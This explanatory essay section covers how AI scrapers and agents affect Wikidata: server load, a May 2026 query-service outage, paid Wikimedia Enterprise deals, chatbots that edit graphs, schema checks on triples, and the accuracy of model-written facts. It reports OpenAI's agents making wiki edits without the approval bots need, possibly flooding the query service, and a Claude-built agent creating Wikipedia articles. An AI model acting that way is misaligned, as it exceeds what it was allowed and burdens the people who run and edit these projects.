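*AI Scrapers vs Wikibase* (Miller, 2025) reports a more direct measurement, from the logs of a small graph at the Pratt Institute's Semantic Lab that runs on the same software as Wikidata. By the end of September 2025, its modest server was receiving about a million requests a day and regularly failing. Only 15% of the traffic came from bots that identified themselves. Most of the rest looked like ordinary browsers, and more than half of all the traffic came from Brazil, an implausible share for a small American research project.

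The lab offers its data as a free bulk download, but the crawlers mostly copied web pages, including many old versions of the same entry. Even OpenAI's GPTBot, which identifies itself, requested structured data only about 8% of the time. Much of this traffic therefore burdens the graph's owner without giving the AI companies the structured data that makes a graph useful.

### The outage of May 2026

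Heavy reading can also slow down editing. On 7 May 2026, scrapers began flooding Wikidata's query service. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026) reports that the overloaded database then began to reject requests, including those from Wikimedia's own program for copying new edits into it. As the database fell further behind, a safeguard began to slow requests to wikidata.org itself, where people and bots make edits.

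Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) summarises Wikimedia's report on the outage, which lasted almost four days. At its peak, half of all outside requests timed out, and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old. If an editor had removed a false date of death during that time, a chatbot that queried one of those servers could have repeated it for most of a day. The engineers took so long to find the main cause because they based their first limits on a sample of one request in 128, which missed it.

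In October 2026 Wikimedia said that agents operated by OpenAI had sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the service and may have contributed to the outage. The agents had also crawled millions of pages, according to Muncaster's *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (2026). OpenAI said it was working with Wikimedia to analyse the activity (Business Standard, *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May*, 2026).

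The evidence against OpenAI's agents in this outage is fairly weak. Wikimedia blamed scrapers in its report but did not name OpenAI. Even in 2017, the service handled millions of requests a day, so a few hundred thousand queries could have done serious damage only if they were concentrated in a short time or unusually demanding.

The service was also fragile for reasons that have little to do with AI. It runs on Blazegraph, database software that its developers abandoned in 2018. Wikidata's *SPARQL query service/WDQS graph split* explains that the graph had become too large for one query service, so in May 2025 Wikimedia moved the data on scholarly articles to a separate one. Wikidata's growth has slowed and nobody has set a year for increasing its capacity, according to the *Technology report* (2026) in The Signpost, a newspaper written by Wikipedia volunteers. When the service fell behind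 in November 2025, engineers saw no obviously abusive traffic with their usual tools, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *WDQS high load/lag incident 2025-11-10* (2025).

Measures against scrapers can harm legitimate users too. Novaknown describes an emergency block in January 2026 that shut out a user whose program made two requests an hour. Around the same time, the company Geneea was blocked from updating the copy of Wikidata it had maintained for years, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Wikidata updater from wikidata-query-rdf is blocked*. Keeping a copy is one of the best ways for a company to use Wikidata without burdening the public service.

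### Lost visits and paid access

AI answers may also reduce visits to the sites they draw on. In 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation found that human page views on Wikipedia had fallen 8% in a year, according to AlternativeTo's *Wikimedia urges AI firms to stop scraping its content* (2025). Bots had previously inflated the figures. Wikimedia Deutschland cites research in which people who read an AI overview visited the listed sources half as often, but it also blames social media and shorter attention spans for the decline.

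Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales called the fall "meaningful" but "not a disaster" in the University of Georgia's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*. The foundation depends on donations and, as Petrillo and Müller point out, on readers who become contributors. The effect on Wikidata is less direct, because most people who receive its facts through Siri or a search panel never visited it anyway. None of these figures is evidence that Wikidata has lost volunteers, but the foundation pays for its servers, so Wikidata would suffer if donations fell.

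Anyone may use Wikimedia's facts for free, but the foundation can charge for faster and more reliable delivery. Its paid service, Wikimedia Enterprise, gives large users access to Wikipedia, Wikidata and other projects. In January 2026 the foundation announced partnerships with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity. *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity* reports that the financial terms are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the payments cover the cost of the traffic. The deals also don't stop scrapers that pretend to be ordinary readers.

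### Chatbots that edit

A chatbot can now add facts to a graph as easily as it can look them up. The server that De Dauw describes has one tool for creating or changing entries and another for adding single statements. In the demonstration, a user asks for entries on ten Belgian libraries. The model finds suitable properties, fills in the founding dates and creates entries for the places where the libraries are. After a second request, it adds each library's website.

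De Dauw warns that the model may choose the wrong property or duplicate an existing entry. Each change appears in the wiki's history with a note naming the tool, and any editor can undo it. The demonstration uses the company's own wiki because Wikidata's bot policy governs edits made in batches.

Wikidata doesn't seem to have a separate rule for edits that a model suggests and a person submits. Wikipedia is stricter. In February 2026, German-language Wikipedia editors voted 208 to 108 to ban text written or edited by language models, though they still allow AI tools for finding errors. The English edition barred model-written content from all articles in March (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*).

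Agents don't always follow such rules. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that OpenAI's agents made test edits on Wikimedia's wikis without the approval that bots need. Almost all the edits were on practice pages, and Wikimedia found no evidence that its data had been compromised. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes an agent built with Anthropic's Claude that created several Wikipedia articles in March 2026. Volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it within days.

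That clue would be missing from Wikidata. A false triple consists of identifiers and perhaps a date, and looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it.

### Checking triples against Wikidata's rules

Software can reject some bad triples before they enter a graph. *Wikontic* (Chepurova, Bulatov and colleagues, 2025) does this using Wikidata's rules about which kinds of thing a property may connect. The system builds a new graph from text and doesn't edit Wikidata, but the same check could screen proposed edits.

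The paper's example is the sentence "In 2010, Christopher Nolan directed the science fiction movie Inception". A language model extracts the triple "Nolan, directed, Inception", labels Nolan as a human and Inception as a film, and attaches the year as a qualifier. The software then looks up which of 2,464 Wikidata properties can connect a human and a film in either direction, including properties that accept a broader class, such as any audiovisual work. The model picks the best of these, here "director", which runs from the film to the person. The software then compares the names with those already in the graph, so that "Nolan" and "Christopher Nolan" don't become two people.

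Chepurova and colleagues tested versions of the system with parts left out. The table gives the share of triples that fit Wikidata's rules and the F1 score on MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions, when a model answers from the triples alone. The two columns come from separate tests with different small models.

| Version | Triples that fit the rules | F1 on MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 96.5% | 55.9 |
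| Without Wikidata's rules | 15.2% | 48.8 |
| Without the rules or the merging of names | 12.4% | 36.9 |
| Without qualifiers | 96.5% | 39.4 |

The rules make the graph much more consistent and moderately more useful, but whether a triple fits the rules doesn't show whether it is true. Most of the triples in the second row fail because they use wording that Wikidata doesn't, and many are probably correct. Leaving out qualifiers doesn't affect the fit, but it lowers F1 by more than twice as much as leaving out the rules.

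### How good are triples written from memory?

*Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) gives the best recent measurement of the accuracy of a graph written by an AI model. The model wrote 38 million triples from memory, as one had for GPTKB. People checked a random sample of 200 triples against the web and judged 94.5% true, 2.0% false, and the rest only plausible or implausible. Most of the graph's entries that are missing from Wikidata were also about real things.

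This supports the hope that AI could fill Wikidata's gaps quickly. Volunteers have recorded a place of birth for only about a third of the people in Wikidata, and a model could propose millions of missing values in days. But a 2% error rate across 38 million triples means 760,000 false ones. Since the estimate comes from four errors in a sample of 200, the true number could be from about 300,000 to 1.9 million.

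Checking the 38 million triples by hand, at one minute each, would take about 633,000 hours, or 53 hours for each of Wikidata's 12,000 volunteers. They would find one false triple for every 50 they checked, and people tend to do such tedious work badly.

A second model could do the first round of checking, but it may make errors similar to those of the first model. In the same study, a language model judged 0.5% of 1,000 triples false, while human judges rated 2.0% of a different, small sample false. This is only weak evidence that the model was too lenient. *SWORD* (2026) turned distorted Wikidata facts into sentences in several languages and found that models did not reject false statements consistently across languages. A model that catches an error in English may therefore miss it in another language, where there may also be fewer volunteers to notice it.

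### When models read what models wrote

Suppose a chatbot makes up the name of the winner of a village race, and a user adds the name to Wikidata. Another chatbot then retrieves the triple and gives the name as a grounded answer, citing Wikidata. Somebody copies the answer to a web page, and a later model trains on both the page and the graph. That model now gives the false name without retrieving it. If an editor uses the model to check the entry, its answer will match, and the editor may cite the web page as a reference.

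Wikimedia Deutschland warns of such a "spiral of distorted knowledge" in Wikipedia. There doesn't seem to be a documented case of the whole loop in Wikidata, and it is unclear how often it happens. But each step is well documented. Models invent facts about obscure subjects, graphs pass on false statements, and language models have trained on Wikidata.

The Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia shows what can happen when there are too few people to check contributions. It received more and more faulty AI translations, and it shut down after its administrator, who was not a native speaker, proposed closing it. Wikidata is far larger and has many more contributors, but parts of it get little attention.

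A better-documented approach is for a model to suggest facts and people to approve them. In 2019, a system trained on the Metropolitan Museum of Art's picture descriptions suggested what other artworks depict, and an online game helped add thousands of these statements to Wikidata, according to Wikipedia. This is much slower than letting a model add facts directly, but a person could check each suggestion by looking at the picture.

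References can break the loop if they lead to sources that don't depend on a model or on Wikidata, such as an official race result rather than a recent web page that names no source. Recording in the statement itself that a model proposed it would also help. De Dauw's server puts the tool's name in the edit history, which an ordinary SPARQL query doesn't return, so a chatbot that retrieves the statement this way gets no indication that a model wrote it.
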